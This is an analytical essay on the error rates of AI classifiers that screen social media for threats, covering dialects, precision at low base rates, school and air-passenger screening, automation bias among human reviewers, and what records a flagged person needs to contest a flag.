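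Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025), in *Think Outside the Data*, interviewed 22 AI experts who work on harmful content in the same four languages, and they too describe systems that struggle. Interviews can identify causes of error, but they don't provide a false positive rate for Tamil or Kiswahili.

### Mixed languages and Latin letters

Many people mix languages and scripts. A Moroccan might switch between Arabic and French in one sentence and write the Arabic in Latin letters, with digits for sounds that Latin letters lack. "Good morning", for example, can be written "sba7 lkhir". Software that identifies the language before choosing a translation system may misidentify it, and a translation system may treat the unfamiliar spelling as a typing error and replace it with a different word.

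Hindi mixed with English causes similar trouble. In the invented post "Yaar, exam ne maar dala", a student complains that an exam has killed him. "Maar dala" means "killed", but the sentence doesn't say who was killed, so a translator has to add that. A classifier that receives only "killed" lacks the context that shows the student is joking.

Some unusual spelling is deliberate. Thakur reports that Maghrebi users disguise words to get past moderation because they fear political censorship. An analyst might take this as a sign of guilt, but people with lawful opinions can also fear censorship.

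*Translate, then Detect* lists switching between languages and irregular spelling among the things that make toxicity hard to detect, but it reports results only by language, not separately for such text. Researchers also tend to remove such text from their datasets. Bazaid and Zubiaga dropped 739 comments, about one in ten, because fewer than two of the three speakers confirmed that the comments were in the right dialect. That makes sense in a study of dialects, but an agency can't drop a tenth of an applicant's posts. There seems to be no published false positive rate for a current model that flags threats in mixed or romanised text.

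### A military model trained on intercepted Arabic

An agency with enough data could try to solve the dialect problem by training its own model. Israel's military intelligence has tried this, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, part of a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian published in March 2025. Three security sources confirmed that Unit 8200, the army's electronic intelligence unit, was building a large language model. One source said the unit had trained it on 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from surveillance of Palestinians. The model was still in training in late 2024, and the reporters couldn't establish whether the army had begun using it.

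The officer who presented himself as the project's leader said in a public lecture that existing models could process only standard Arabic, so the army needed one based "on the dialects that hate us". His technical point was reasonable at the time, and a model trained on spoken Palestinian Arabic would be less likely to misread a greeting. But the unit trained its model on the private conversations of people whom nobody suspected of anything.

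The same investigation describes smaller language models that the army already uses. Two sources said these models help the army find Palestinians who express anger at the occupation or a desire to attack soldiers or settlers. Another described a model that looks for words indicating "troublemaking". Even a model that made no errors in Arabic would flag harmless people under these definitions, because someone can be angry at the occupation without planning an attack.

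Commanders can also read the intercepted material in Hebrew translation and choose suspects for arrest without knowing Arabic, as the police did in 2017. Sources told +972 Magazine that the models had contributed to a significant increase in arrests. They saw the number of arrests as a more pressing problem than the models' accuracy, since a vague suspicion is often enough for detention without trial. These accounts come mostly from anonymous sources and give no error rate for the language models. The army declined to answer specific questions and said it uses such tools through "a rigorous process led by professionals" to ensure maximum accuracy.

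### Checks for each language

An agency should measure the false positive rate separately for each language and dialect before it screens anyone who writes in it. Native speakers have to label the original posts. If they label translations, a greeting mistranslated as a threat will be labeled a threat, and the evaluation will count the classifier's false flag as correct.

The sample must also be large enough in every dialect. The Algerian test set in *ArabicDialectSafety* has only about 40 safe texts. A classifier that flagged none of them could still wrongly flag 7% of safe Algerian texts overall.

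When the system flags a post, a speaker of the dialect should read the original before an official relies on it, so the agency needs to keep the text in its original script next to the translation. One competent speaker can usually settle what the words mean, as with the greeting, but judging whether they are hostile is harder and needs more than one reader. Bazaid and Zubiaga's native speakers disagreed on 34% of the comments, and the strictest Moroccan labeller called 55% of them sexist while the most lenient called 33% sexist.

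Difficulty finding speakers of every dialect is a fair reason for agencies to screen fewer languages, but it doesn't make an unchecked flag more reliable. The tests above cover sexism, hate speech, toxicity and unsafe requests. There seem to be no published tests of 2026's leading models on threats or extremism in Moroccan Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil or Quechua, so an agency can't take an error rate from existing research. If the student's lawyer asks how often the system wrongly flags harmless posts, the agency has to give the rate for Moroccan Arabic, not for "Arabic" or for all languages together.

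## From an error rate to the number of people wrongly flagged

Suppose the agency tests its classifier on Moroccan Arabic and tells the student's lawyer that it wrongly flags 1% of harmless people. The probability that a flagged person is a threat, called precision, depends on how rare real threats are as well as on this false positive rate. An official who concluded from the 1% figure that a flagged person is 99% likely to be a threat would be confusing the two measures.

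### Precision when threats are rare

An agency screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 fit its definition of a threat. Its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, both counted by person. It correctly flags 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 9,999 of the other 999,900. Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are correct, so precision is about 0.9%.

The general formula is:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

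The numerator is the share of everyone screened who is correctly flagged. The denominator adds the share who are wrongly flagged. The result here is (0.9 × 0.0001) / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999), or about 0.009.

Better recall would hardly help, because precision would still be about 1% even if the classifier caught all 100 threats. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would leave about 1,000 wrong flags and raise precision to about 8%. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. To show that it had reached that rate, by the rule of three, the agency would have to test more than 33,000 harmless people without one wrong flag.

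The flag is still evidence, because it raises the chance that a given person is a threat from one in 10,000 to about one in 112. That chance can justify reading the original post, but it is far too low to justify refusing a visa.

Agencies seldom know the base rate, so it is worth trying several. The table assumes 90% recall throughout.

| People per million who fit the definition | Precision at a 1% false positive rate | Precision at a 0.1% false positive rate |
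|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 48% | 90% |

If an agency runs the classifier only on people it already has some reason to suspect, the base rate is higher and a larger share of flags are correct. This is a good argument for screening fewer people. But an agency can also raise the base rate by loosening its definition of what should be flagged, until most flags are correct even though few identify anyone dangerous.

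The number of people wrongly flagged depends on how many are screened as well as on the error rate. The State Department requires roughly 15 million visa applicants a year to list their social media accounts, according to *Timeline of Social Media Monitoring for Vetting* by the Brennan Center, a legal institute that opposes these checks. If a classifier with a 1% false positive rate screened them all, it would wrongly flag about 150,000 people a year.

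Saira Hussain, a lawyer at EFF, told Rubin that adding AI to social media checks makes mistakes even more likely. The number of mistakes can rise even if the software is more accurate than the officers it assists. An officer who wrongly flags 5% of 10,000 harmless people makes 500 mistakes, while software that wrongly flags 1% of a million makes 10,000.

### Many posts by one person

The figures above count people, but sellers and researchers usually test classifiers on single posts. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless posts and each error is independent of the others, the chance that it flags none of the student's 500 posts is 0.999^500, or about 61%. If an agency flags a person over a single post, she therefore has about a 39% chance of being wrongly flagged. Someone with 50 harmless posts has a 5% chance, and someone with 5,000 has a 99% chance. Keeping the student's risk to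 1% would require a classifier that wrongly flags only about one harmless post in 50,000.

Real errors aren't independent, because a classifier that misreads one of a person's jokes will probably misread the next. Suppose 1,000 students have 500 harmless posts each, and the average false positive rate is again 0.1%. With independent errors, about 394 students get at least one wrong flag. Now suppose all the errors fall on 50 students whose writing style the classifier misreads, and it wrongly flags 2% of their posts. The average is still 0.1%, but about 50 students get wrongly flagged instead of 394.

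Correlated errors therefore affect fewer people but leave them in a much worse position. Each of the 50 students receives about ten wrong flags. Ten flags look like a pattern of behaviour to an official, but the model may have made the same mistake ten times.

An agency might try to reduce errors by requiring three flagged posts before it flags a person. If errors were independent, this would cut the student's risk from 39% to about 1.4%. But more than 99% of the 50 students whose style the classifier misclassifies would still reach three flags. The rule would also miss a person who makes one real threat and otherwise posts about football. Before relying on it, the agency should test the rule on the complete accounts of many harmless people and count how many it flags.

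### What moving the threshold costs

In these invented figures, one classifier screens the same million people, 100 of them real threats, at four different thresholds.

| Threshold | Threats missed | People wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| Medium | 10 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| High | 30 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Very high | 60 | 100 | 29% |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches 20 more threats and adds about 9,000 wrong flags, or 450 for each extra threat. Lowering it again, from medium to low, catches only eight more threats and adds about 5,000 wrong flags for each one. The low threshold would look best if an agency reported only its recall.

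Whether finding one more threat justifies 450 wrong flags depends on the consequences of a wrong flag. Many people would accept the trade if a wrong flag took up ten minutes of an analyst's time, but few would if it put a harmless person in jail for a night. An agency should therefore set the threshold again whenever it changes what happens to flagged people, because a threshold chosen for sorting files is too low for ordering arrests.

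### A group with twice the error rate

Suppose 100,000 of the million people write in a dialect, and the classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless people in that group and 1% of everyone else. Suppose also that real threats are equally rare in both groups and the classifier flags 90% of them in each.

| | Dialect speakers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Correct flags | 9 | 81 |
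| Wrong flags | 2,000 | 8,999 |
| Share of people flagged | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Precision | 0.4% | 0.9% |

Dialect speakers are 10% of the people screened but 18% of those wrongly flagged. A flag against a dialect speaker is half as likely to be correct as a flag against anyone else, so an official who gives every flag the same weight treats dialect speakers unfairly. Someone who compares the share of each group that is flagged would conclude that dialect speakers are twice as dangerous, although the two groups are equally dangerous in this example.

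If the error rate per post doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the chance of at least one wrong flag in 500 posts rises from 39% to 63%, again assuming independent errors. A doubled rate is realistic, since Dorn and colleagues found an even larger gap for anger in dialect-heavy tweets.

### School monitoring software

Records from systems already in use show how often reviewers uphold a flag. Officials checked flags by hand in the three programmes below, and the counts are public for two of the programmes. Public accounts don't show that the programmes use large language models, and one of them doesn't process speech at all.

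American schools use programs such as Gaggle to monitor what pupils write on school accounts and devices. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports on an Associated Press analysis of records from Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 that came from homework. One student said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

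The officials judged that a little over a third of the alerts deserved attention. That is far higher than 0.9%, probably because the software looks for things that are much more common than planned attacks, such as signs of self-harm and bullying. The standard for a correct alert was also low, since an incident can be worth a conversation with a pupil without being a threat. The figure leaves out any pupils in danger whom the software missed.

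The school safety programme in Polk County, Florida, a district with more than 100,000 students, received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. These led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations for mental health assessment, or about one for every seven alerts. This figure reflects what officials did, not whether they were right to do it, so it isn't a hit rate.

Lurye reports that companies don't disclose false alarm rates, so the public learns them only if schools count the false alarms themselves. Defenders of the software in Lawrence say it has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If so, it may well have saved lives, even with a high share of false alarms. Lawrence later adjusted the software's settings to reduce false alerts, but Lurye gives no figures for how this affected the real ones.

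### Air-passenger screening in Europe

EU law requires airlines to send booking data to national police units. Software compares the data with police databases and with patterns of suspicious travel, such as a route that is longer and more expensive than a tourist would choose. Staff must check every match by hand before anyone acts on it.

In *Ligue des droits humains*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) noted that at least five out of six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out on review to be wrongly flagged. The court relied on a staff paper by the European Commission (2020). In 2019, the software flagged 0.59% of passengers and reviewers forwarded 0.11%, so they rejected about 81% of flags. In 2018, the figures were 0.25% and 0.04%, so they rejected about 84%. The court's fraction, about 83%, is slightly too high for 2019.

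Germany has published figures for longer. Those for 2019 and 2020 appear in *Passenger data at German police* (2021), and the rest come from three papers from the German parliament (the Bundestag): *Aktueller Stand der Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland und in der Europäischen Union*, *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026).

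| Year | Flagged by software | Unit | Upheld on review | Share upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 111,588 | Hits | 1,960 | 2% |
| 2020 | 78,179 | Hits | 5,347 | 7% |
| 2022 | 441,608 | Hits | 87,845 | 20% |
| 2023 | 383,778 | Hits | 68,856 | 18% |
| 2024 | 214,240 | Cases | 89,982 | 42% |
| 2025 | 247,042 | Cases | 100,406 | 41% |

At least part of the jump in 2024 comes from a change in what the government counted. One passenger on one trip can produce several hits. The 2023 figures compare individual hits with upheld cases, which makes the share upheld look too low. From 2024, the government grouped the hits into cases before counting them. Two hit rates are comparable only if both count the same thing.

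The rate also depends on what counts as success, so a minister and a critic could honestly cite very different figures for the same programme in the same year. In 2025, reviewers upheld 41% of cases. Officers then confirmed in person that 12,819 travellers were the people named in an alert, about 5% of the cases the software flagged. Of these travellers, 1,556 were wanted for arrest, which is 0.6% of flagged cases. The 5% understates precision, because some wanted people book a flight and never board it, and many alerts concern objects such as documents, for which the government has no record of results.

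Most of these flags come from comparing names with a list. They are often wrong because two people have similar names or because the booking has no date of birth, and a passport usually shows whether the match is right. A flag for hostile speech is harder to check, since no document shows what the student meant. The pattern matches are more like speech flags than the name matches are, because they too predict risk from what someone does. Germany had 4,615 pattern matches in 2025, but the government doesn't report how many reviewers upheld.

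### The early Homeland Security pilots

The US social media pilots of 2015 and 2016 provide no usable hit rate, although they ought to be the best evidence because officials were checking what immigrants wrote. DHS OIG found that the first pilot had not defined a successful outcome. USCIS counted the applicants with confirmed accounts, but without a benchmark the inspectors couldn't tell whether that number was good or bad, and it is redacted in the public version of their review. ICE chose some measures for its own pilot but had no plan for using them to judge whether the programme worked.

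USCIS did conclude that the tool in its April 2016 pilot was not viable for automated screening, and that officers were better at finding applicants' accounts by hand. The department accepted the inspectors' recommendation and promised to develop benchmarks. It also argued that nobody in government or industry could screen social media on a large scale when the work began. That is a fair defence of running pilots, but a pilot without a measure of success can't show whether large-scale screening has become possible.

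Later evidence suggests that the screening found little. According to the Brennan Center, documents released in 2018 show that the USCIS pilots were largely ineffective at identifying national security concerns. The documents are heavily redacted, and even a good classifier would find few threats if few existed. In 2021, the White House budget office rejected a plan to collect account names from an estimated 33 million people a year, concluding that the department had not "adequately demonstrated the practical utility" of collecting them.

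The failures of these tools show that an agency can run a screening programme for years without learning how many of its flags are right. To find out, it would need to record whether a reviewer upheld each flag and why. It would also need people to check a random sample of unflagged applicants, because reviewing flags can't reveal threats the software missed. These tools are a decade old, so their failures don't show that a 2026 language model would fail.

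### When a flag only orders a queue

Supporters of screening argue persuasively that a flag with 0.9% precision can be an excellent way to decide whose file to read first, even though it would be a terrible reason to punish someone. In the opening example, the classifier cuts the number of files to read from 1,000,000 to 10,089, and the flagged files include 90 of the 100 threats. A random selection of the same size would include about one. At ten minutes per file, one analyst could read the flagged files in about a year.

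The European Commission defends passenger screening on these grounds. Because reviewers discard most matches, police receive the data of only about one passenger in 900. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that the false positives don't make the system unsuitable for fighting terrorism and serious crime, but added that its suitability essentially depends on the human checks working properly. *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, by the digital rights network EDRi, argues instead that an error rate of five in six is ample evidence that the automated analysis is unsuitable.

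The court's argument is stronger on the arithmetic, because low precision alone doesn't make a sorting tool useless. But the defence works only if a wrongly flagged person ends up no worse off than someone the software never flagged. That requires an analyst to read the original post before anybody acts, and soon enough that the wait doesn't harm the person. The analyst also has to recognise that the flag is wrong, which isn't guaranteed. Once the flag is cleared, no later officer should be able to hold it against the person.

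Schools have already broken these conditions. In Lawrence, Gaggle's software flagged pictures from a photography class as nudity and deleted them from the students' accounts before anyone reviewed them. Students could show that the flag was wrong only because some had copies on their own devices.

In a school chat, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose friends had teased her by calling her Mexican made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Lurye reports that the joke set off the school's monitoring software and that police arrested her before the morning was over. According to her mother, they strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. State law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which leaves little time for anyone to read the rest of the chat. The chief executive of Gaggle, which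 makes the software, said the school hadn't used it as intended and he wished the school had treated the joke as a "teachable moment". The company may intend its alerts as early warnings, but the school and the law determine what happens to a child who is flagged.

Review can do harm even when the flag is correct. Newsday reports that records from schools in Vancouver, Washington, show at least six students whose writing potentially revealed to officials that they were gay, transgender or questioning their gender. An official who clears such a flag still knows what the student wrote. The Commission concedes that a false positive intrudes on a passenger's rights more than storing the data does, because staff then look at the data.

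Files sent to the front of the queue also get closer scrutiny. Suppose a full review turns up an unrelated fault, such as a wrong date on a form, in 5% of files. Among the 100,000 dialect speakers in the earlier example, reviews of the 2,000 wrongly flagged files would expose about 100 such faults. Among 100,000 other people, reviews of 1,000 wrongly flagged files would expose about 50. If officials refuse applications over these faults, dialect speakers would lose twice as many visas as equally careful applicants, even though analysts cleared every flag.

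A flag can also do harm through delay. If the student's file waits six weeks for review and her course starts in four, she misses the start of term even though no one has decided against her. The USCIS pilot used a commercial product's scores to order a queue in this way, picking cases of people who had entered on fiancé visas. USCIS withheld the results, so outsiders can't tell whether the people it picked waited longer or fared worse.

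A cleared flag can also stay on file. Since 2017, the Department of Homeland Security has kept social media handles and search results in immigrants' official files. The Brennan Center says the department stores these files for 100 years after the person's birth. A 20-year-old student's file would last another 80 years, whether or not it includes a note that an analyst cleared the flag.

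## Reviewing a flag and keeping a record that can be answered

A flag that only sets the order in which files are reviewed does little harm if the analyst who opens the file recognises when the flag is wrong. Suppose the analyst sees the student's whole post next to a red "threat" label. The label may make the analyst start to doubt that the post is a joke, even if they would have seen the joke at once without the label.

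### How often reviewers catch a wrong answer

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested a task close to this one. They showed 450 people in Germany a simulated feed with ten harmless posts and two illegal ones, and asked them to report the illegal posts under the right provision of German criminal law. A third had no AI help, a third saw one provision recommended by AI with a short rationale, and a third saw AI arguments for and against several provisions. Each person with AI help got correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on the other.

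When the single recommendation was wrong, 46% of people still chose the right provision. Among those who saw arguments on both sides, 74% did, even though the arguments for the wrong provision were stronger. When the advice was correct, the figures were 87% and 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. People found it easier to reject an irrelevant provision than one that nearly fitted. The advice concerned only illegal posts, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would clear a harmless post that software had flagged.

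Reviewers also struggle with mistakes they can spot only by understanding a rule. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports. Participants caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the task's definitions. An analyst deciding whether a post "supports terrorism" also has to apply a definition.

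When a question depends on interpretation, a model's suggestion can change what reviewers see in a text. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to label quotes from community discussions by theme. Without help, a majority of the five people reading each quote chose about 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When other people saw GPT-4's labels first, that share rose to between 81% and 87%. The people who saw the labels worked no faster but felt more confident.

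The rise makes people's agreement with GPT-4 weak evidence that the model was right, but it doesn't prove that they accepted mistakes, because some of the model's labels may have been reasonable. When the researchers scored GPT-4 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 out of 1, although its answers were the same. An agency that measures precision by counting how many flags its reviewers uphold can get an inflated figure in the same way.

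Professionals may be harder to mislead. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their work. When studies of this kind did find the bias, the evidence for it was much weaker.

Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six invented cases after 20 hours of training on AI. Those who could consult error-free advice from ChatGPT-4o scored 85% on average. Those whose advice contained serious errors in three cases scored 73%, and the gap was 14 points after adjustment. About 70% of the doctors chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had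 no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) counted separately how often AI advice improved and worsened medical experts' judgments. The experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, they reversed their answer to match the AI 67 times. Of these reversals, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Those 38 were about 7% of all assessments, but the advice was sometimes correct, so the rate must have been higher among assessments where it was wrong. Time pressure didn't make these harmful reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

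*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether professionals would correct a biased system. The 1,411 participants, who worked in human resources or banking, chose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some decided alone, while others had advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality or from one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned participants using the discriminatory model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as readily as others followed the fair one. They favoured men, whereas participants who decided alone favoured women.

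Reviewers can absorb a system's bias even if they often overrule it. Even when the model rated one applicant much higher, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so the researchers describe their behaviour as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and argues that people can't do what the policies ask. He thinks requiring human review makes a faulty system look safe and helps agencies and sellers avoid responsibility for its errors. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its planned oversight works, and the public would review both before the agency adopts the system. The newer experiments support his demand for evidence more than his pessimism, since Sekwenz and colleagues got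 far more right answers from people just by changing how they presented wrong advice.

### How many flags people can read

A reviewer who spends two minutes on each flag can clear 30 an hour, so 30 reviewers can clear 7,200 in an eight-hour day. ICE plans to use a team of nearly 30 contractors, and Zignal Labs, which makes its monitoring platform, claims to analyse 8 billion posts a day. At that rate, the team could read only about one in every 1.1 million of those posts.

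The team would see only the posts the software flagged, but there could still be far too many to review. If a classifier screened all 8 billion posts a day and wrongly flagged 0.1%, the team would need more than 1,100 days to review the roughly 8 million wrong flags from a single day. The agency would have to narrow the search, raise the threshold for flagging or spend less time on each flag.

Two minutes is a short time to review a flag. In the German experiment, people given one correct AI recommendation took a median of almost three and a half minutes on a report, and those who weighed arguments took almost four. At four minutes per flag, 30 reviewers could clear only 3,600 a day. VTDigger reports that ICE's plans would also let the agency ask its contractors to find information about a target's relatives and coworkers, which might leave them even less time for checking.

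A narrower programme is easier to staff. At ten minutes per file, 30 reviewers could read the 10,089 flagged files in the earlier example in about seven working days.

Reviewers must also know the languages of the posts they review. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated moderation with the staffing that platforms report. In the simulation, users of English, French and German would see meaningfully less hate speech, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese would remain "effectively unmoderated". A government agency with similar staffing gaps would have to leave Arabic posts waiting or give them to someone who can read only the translation.

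Kath and colleagues make a good case for using language models to save reviewers' time. A model could handle the easy cases and, for the hard ones, point the reviewer to the relevant part of the policy. This works only if the model correctly identifies the hard cases. When it misreads a dialect with high confidence, it may classify the post as an easy case.

### Ways of arranging the review

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, and an agency can change the last two.

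Reviewers could record their own judgement of a post before seeing the model's verdict. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which summarises earlier research, reports that delaying the AI's answer this way reduces automation bias more reliably than adding explanations. However, three broadly similar measures failed in a study of 373 people making psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, a task much closer to judging threats.

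Hiding the software's verdict also achieves little if every post in the queue was flagged, since reviewers then know the verdict. The agency can mix in randomly chosen unflagged posts. This makes reviewers' judgement more independent and shows how many threats the software misses, but it leaves reviewers less time for flagged posts.

Having two people read each flag helps only if their mistakes differ. Suppose each reader wrongly upholds 20% of false flags, and the agency acts only when both uphold. With independent mistakes, 4% of false flags would survive. If both readers misunderstand the same dialect, nearly 20% could. Schroeder and colleagues found that all five readers agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions, but on 38% when the interface had already highlighted those labels. Each reader should therefore judge the post without seeing the flag or the other's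 answer. Requiring two readers to agree doubles the work and means more threats are missed. If each reader correctly upholds 90% of real threats, both will uphold only about 81%.

A supervisor can measure reviewers' accuracy directly by slipping posts with known answers into the queue, with safeguards so that no official acts on them, and counting the mistakes. By the rule of three, a reviewer who correctly clears all 60 planted harmless posts probably upholds fewer than 5% of similar false flags. The test should include jokes, quotations and posts that fall just outside the definition, because a reviewer who catches every obvious error may still miss most errors that depend on a rule.

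Reviewers also need the authority to dismiss a flag, and dismissing it shouldn't take more work than upholding it. In the emissions experiment, some people had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They made fewer corrections and let more errors through than the other participants. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. For an agency, letting an error through can mean that someone loses a visa, so the higher overall accuracy does little to make up for the missed errors. The agency can ask for written reasons both when reviewers uphold a flag and when they dismiss one.

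Reviewers with formal authority to overrule a flag may not use it if they expect trouble for doing so. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. For a threat label, the guidance could be as simple as "Dismiss the flag if the rest of the post shows that the writer plans no injury or damage."

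Finally, the agency can track how often each reviewer overrules the software. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) treats an official who never does so as evidence that oversight is not meaningful. A high rate is harder to interpret. In the earlier example, only 90 of the 10,089 flags were correct, so a reviewer who dismissed 80% of them would look independent but would still have upheld at least 1,900 wrong flags. Supervisors need to compare the rate with the system's tested precision and with the reviewer's results on planted cases.

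Warnings about doubtful advice may help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors consulted ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice was wrong in half the cases. Some doctors also saw its usual accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each answer, based on ratings by three other language models. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. An agency could have other models rate its flags, although the models might all misread the same slang.

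### What the agency has to keep

A later reviewer can check a flag only if the agency saved what the first reviewer and the model had in front of them.

| What to keep | What it lets someone check |
|---|---|
| The original post, with its date, thread and any images or sound | Whether the system dropped context |
| The evidence linking the account to the person | Whether the post is hers |
| The text in its original language, each translation, and who or what produced it | Whether the translation changed the meaning |
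| The model's exact version, its settings and the date of the run | Which test results apply |
| The full prompt and everything else the model received | What the model was looking for, and what might have swayed it |
| The score, the threshold and the verdict | How close the post was to passing |
| The reviewer's decision and reasons, and what was on the screen | Whether a person judged the post or only the label |

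When the software flags a post, the agency should save the post and its thread, because the writer may delete it or the platform may take it down. Bennett (2025) writes that ICE's monitoring plan would turn public posts into leads that feed directly into the agency's databases. A lead stored there without its source post would be hard for a later officer to check.

The record should list any earlier flag or score among the inputs. Mackler describes Hurricane Score, an algorithm that ICE used to estimate whether someone in a monitoring programme would abscond. It took into account how closely the agency was already supervising the person, so stricter supervision raised the score, which could then justify supervising the person even more strictly. If a file doesn't show that an old flag contributed to a new one, an official may mistake the two for independent evidence.

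Reviewers should give their reasons in their own words, recorded separately from the model's explanation. "She says she will send forty emails a day" shows that somebody read the post, while "AI identified a threat" only repeats the flag. AI help may not improve these reasons. When Sekwenz and colleagues had trained coders rate what people wrote, neither form of assistance made a reliable difference. Kath and colleagues describe tools for academic peer review that prompt reviewers to clarify vague comments, and an agency could use a similar tool for entries such as "concerning language".

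Keeping so much evidence means the government holds more of what people have said, including replies from friends whom nobody flagged, so the agency should restrict access and set a deletion date. If it deleted the post but kept the flag, the person would face an accusation that nobody could check. It should therefore keep the evidence for as long as any official can use the flag, and then delete both together.

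### Explanations and repeat runs

A language model's written explanation is a different kind of evidence from the rest of the file because the model produces it the same way as the verdict, by predicting text, and not by logging how it reached its answer. Reasons written after the verdict can't have influenced it, while reasoning written beforehand can affect the verdict but may leave out other influences.

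A model's explanation for a flag could leave out the influence of earlier judgments. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a study of models that evaluate other work, reports that a false claim from an earlier screening could change a model's verdict even when the model could inspect the evidence itself. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), another study of such models, warns that seeing earlier scores compromises a model's independence. If a flatmate's tip has already put the label "possible threat" in the student's file, a model that receives the label might flag her post partly because of it but cite only the words "blow up" in its explanation.

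Telling the model to ignore such labels doesn't fully solve the problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* also found that suppressing changes caused by earlier information can remove helpful corrections. An agency could run the model first on the post alone, then with the rest of the file, and keep both answers.

Explanations can also make reviewers more likely to accept wrong recommendations, according to research cited in *AI Watchdog*. In five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task from scratch. A reviewer can easily check an explanation that quotes the student's post if the post is on the screen, but can't easily check a claim that an Arabic phrase has a violent meaning without speaking the dialect.

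A tester can check a model's explanation by changing the words it cites. If the explanation for flagging the student's post cites "blow up", the tester can replace those words with "flood" and run the post again. If the model still flags the post, something else in the input also matters. If the flag disappears, the words mattered, but the model may still have misinterpreted them.

Running the same post again may produce a different answer because many models choose their words partly at random. If a model flags a post in 60% of runs, two runs will disagree 48% of the time. A different model version, prompt or thread can also change the result. To repeat the test usefully, the agency needs the same model version and all the original inputs, and it should run the post many times and report every result. A flag in 11 of 20 runs would show that the model's answer is unstable. A flag in all 20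 runs could still be wrong, because the model may misread the post the same way each time.

### Answering the flag

A person can answer a flag on at least five grounds, and each depends on different parts of the record. She also has to know which post the agency is relying on. If the agency writes only of "concerns about your online activity", the student would have to guess which of 500 posts it means.

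The student might say that the account isn't hers, or that someone else wrote the post. To assess this, an official needs the username, the evidence for the match and the name of whoever confirmed it. A shared name and university would be weak evidence, while an account she had listed on her visa application would be strong. This ground fails for her because she wrote the joke on her own account.

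Mistranslation doesn't apply to her case either, because she wrote in English. If she had written in Moroccan Arabic, she would need the original text beside the translation and a reader who speaks the dialect.

Her best answer is that the software misread her joke. To show this, she needs the whole post and preferably the replies, where a friend may have joked about the registrar's inbox. If the agency kept only the first sentence, she can produce the rest only if the post is still online or she saved a copy.

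She can also argue that the rule doesn't cover the post, even if the agency's reading of the post is accepted. Suppose an official accepts that she meant emails but says that forty a day is harassment. If the rule covers only threats to injure people or damage property, the flag is still wrong. To make this argument, she needs both the definition in the prompt and the legal provision behind the decision, since the two may differ.

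The last ground is that the speech is lawful. Suppose she had written, "The registrar's office is a disgrace and the university should abolish it." The model would be right to call that hostile, so she would have no misreading to correct, but hostility isn't an offence. The Intercept likewise notes that a post critical of ICE, or even hostile to it, isn't against the law. To use this ground, she needs to know the official's reasons and the legal power the official relied on, because the model's score can't show whether the state may punish what she wrote. Countries differ in how far the law protects a visa holder in that position and in whether the agency must give her those reasons.

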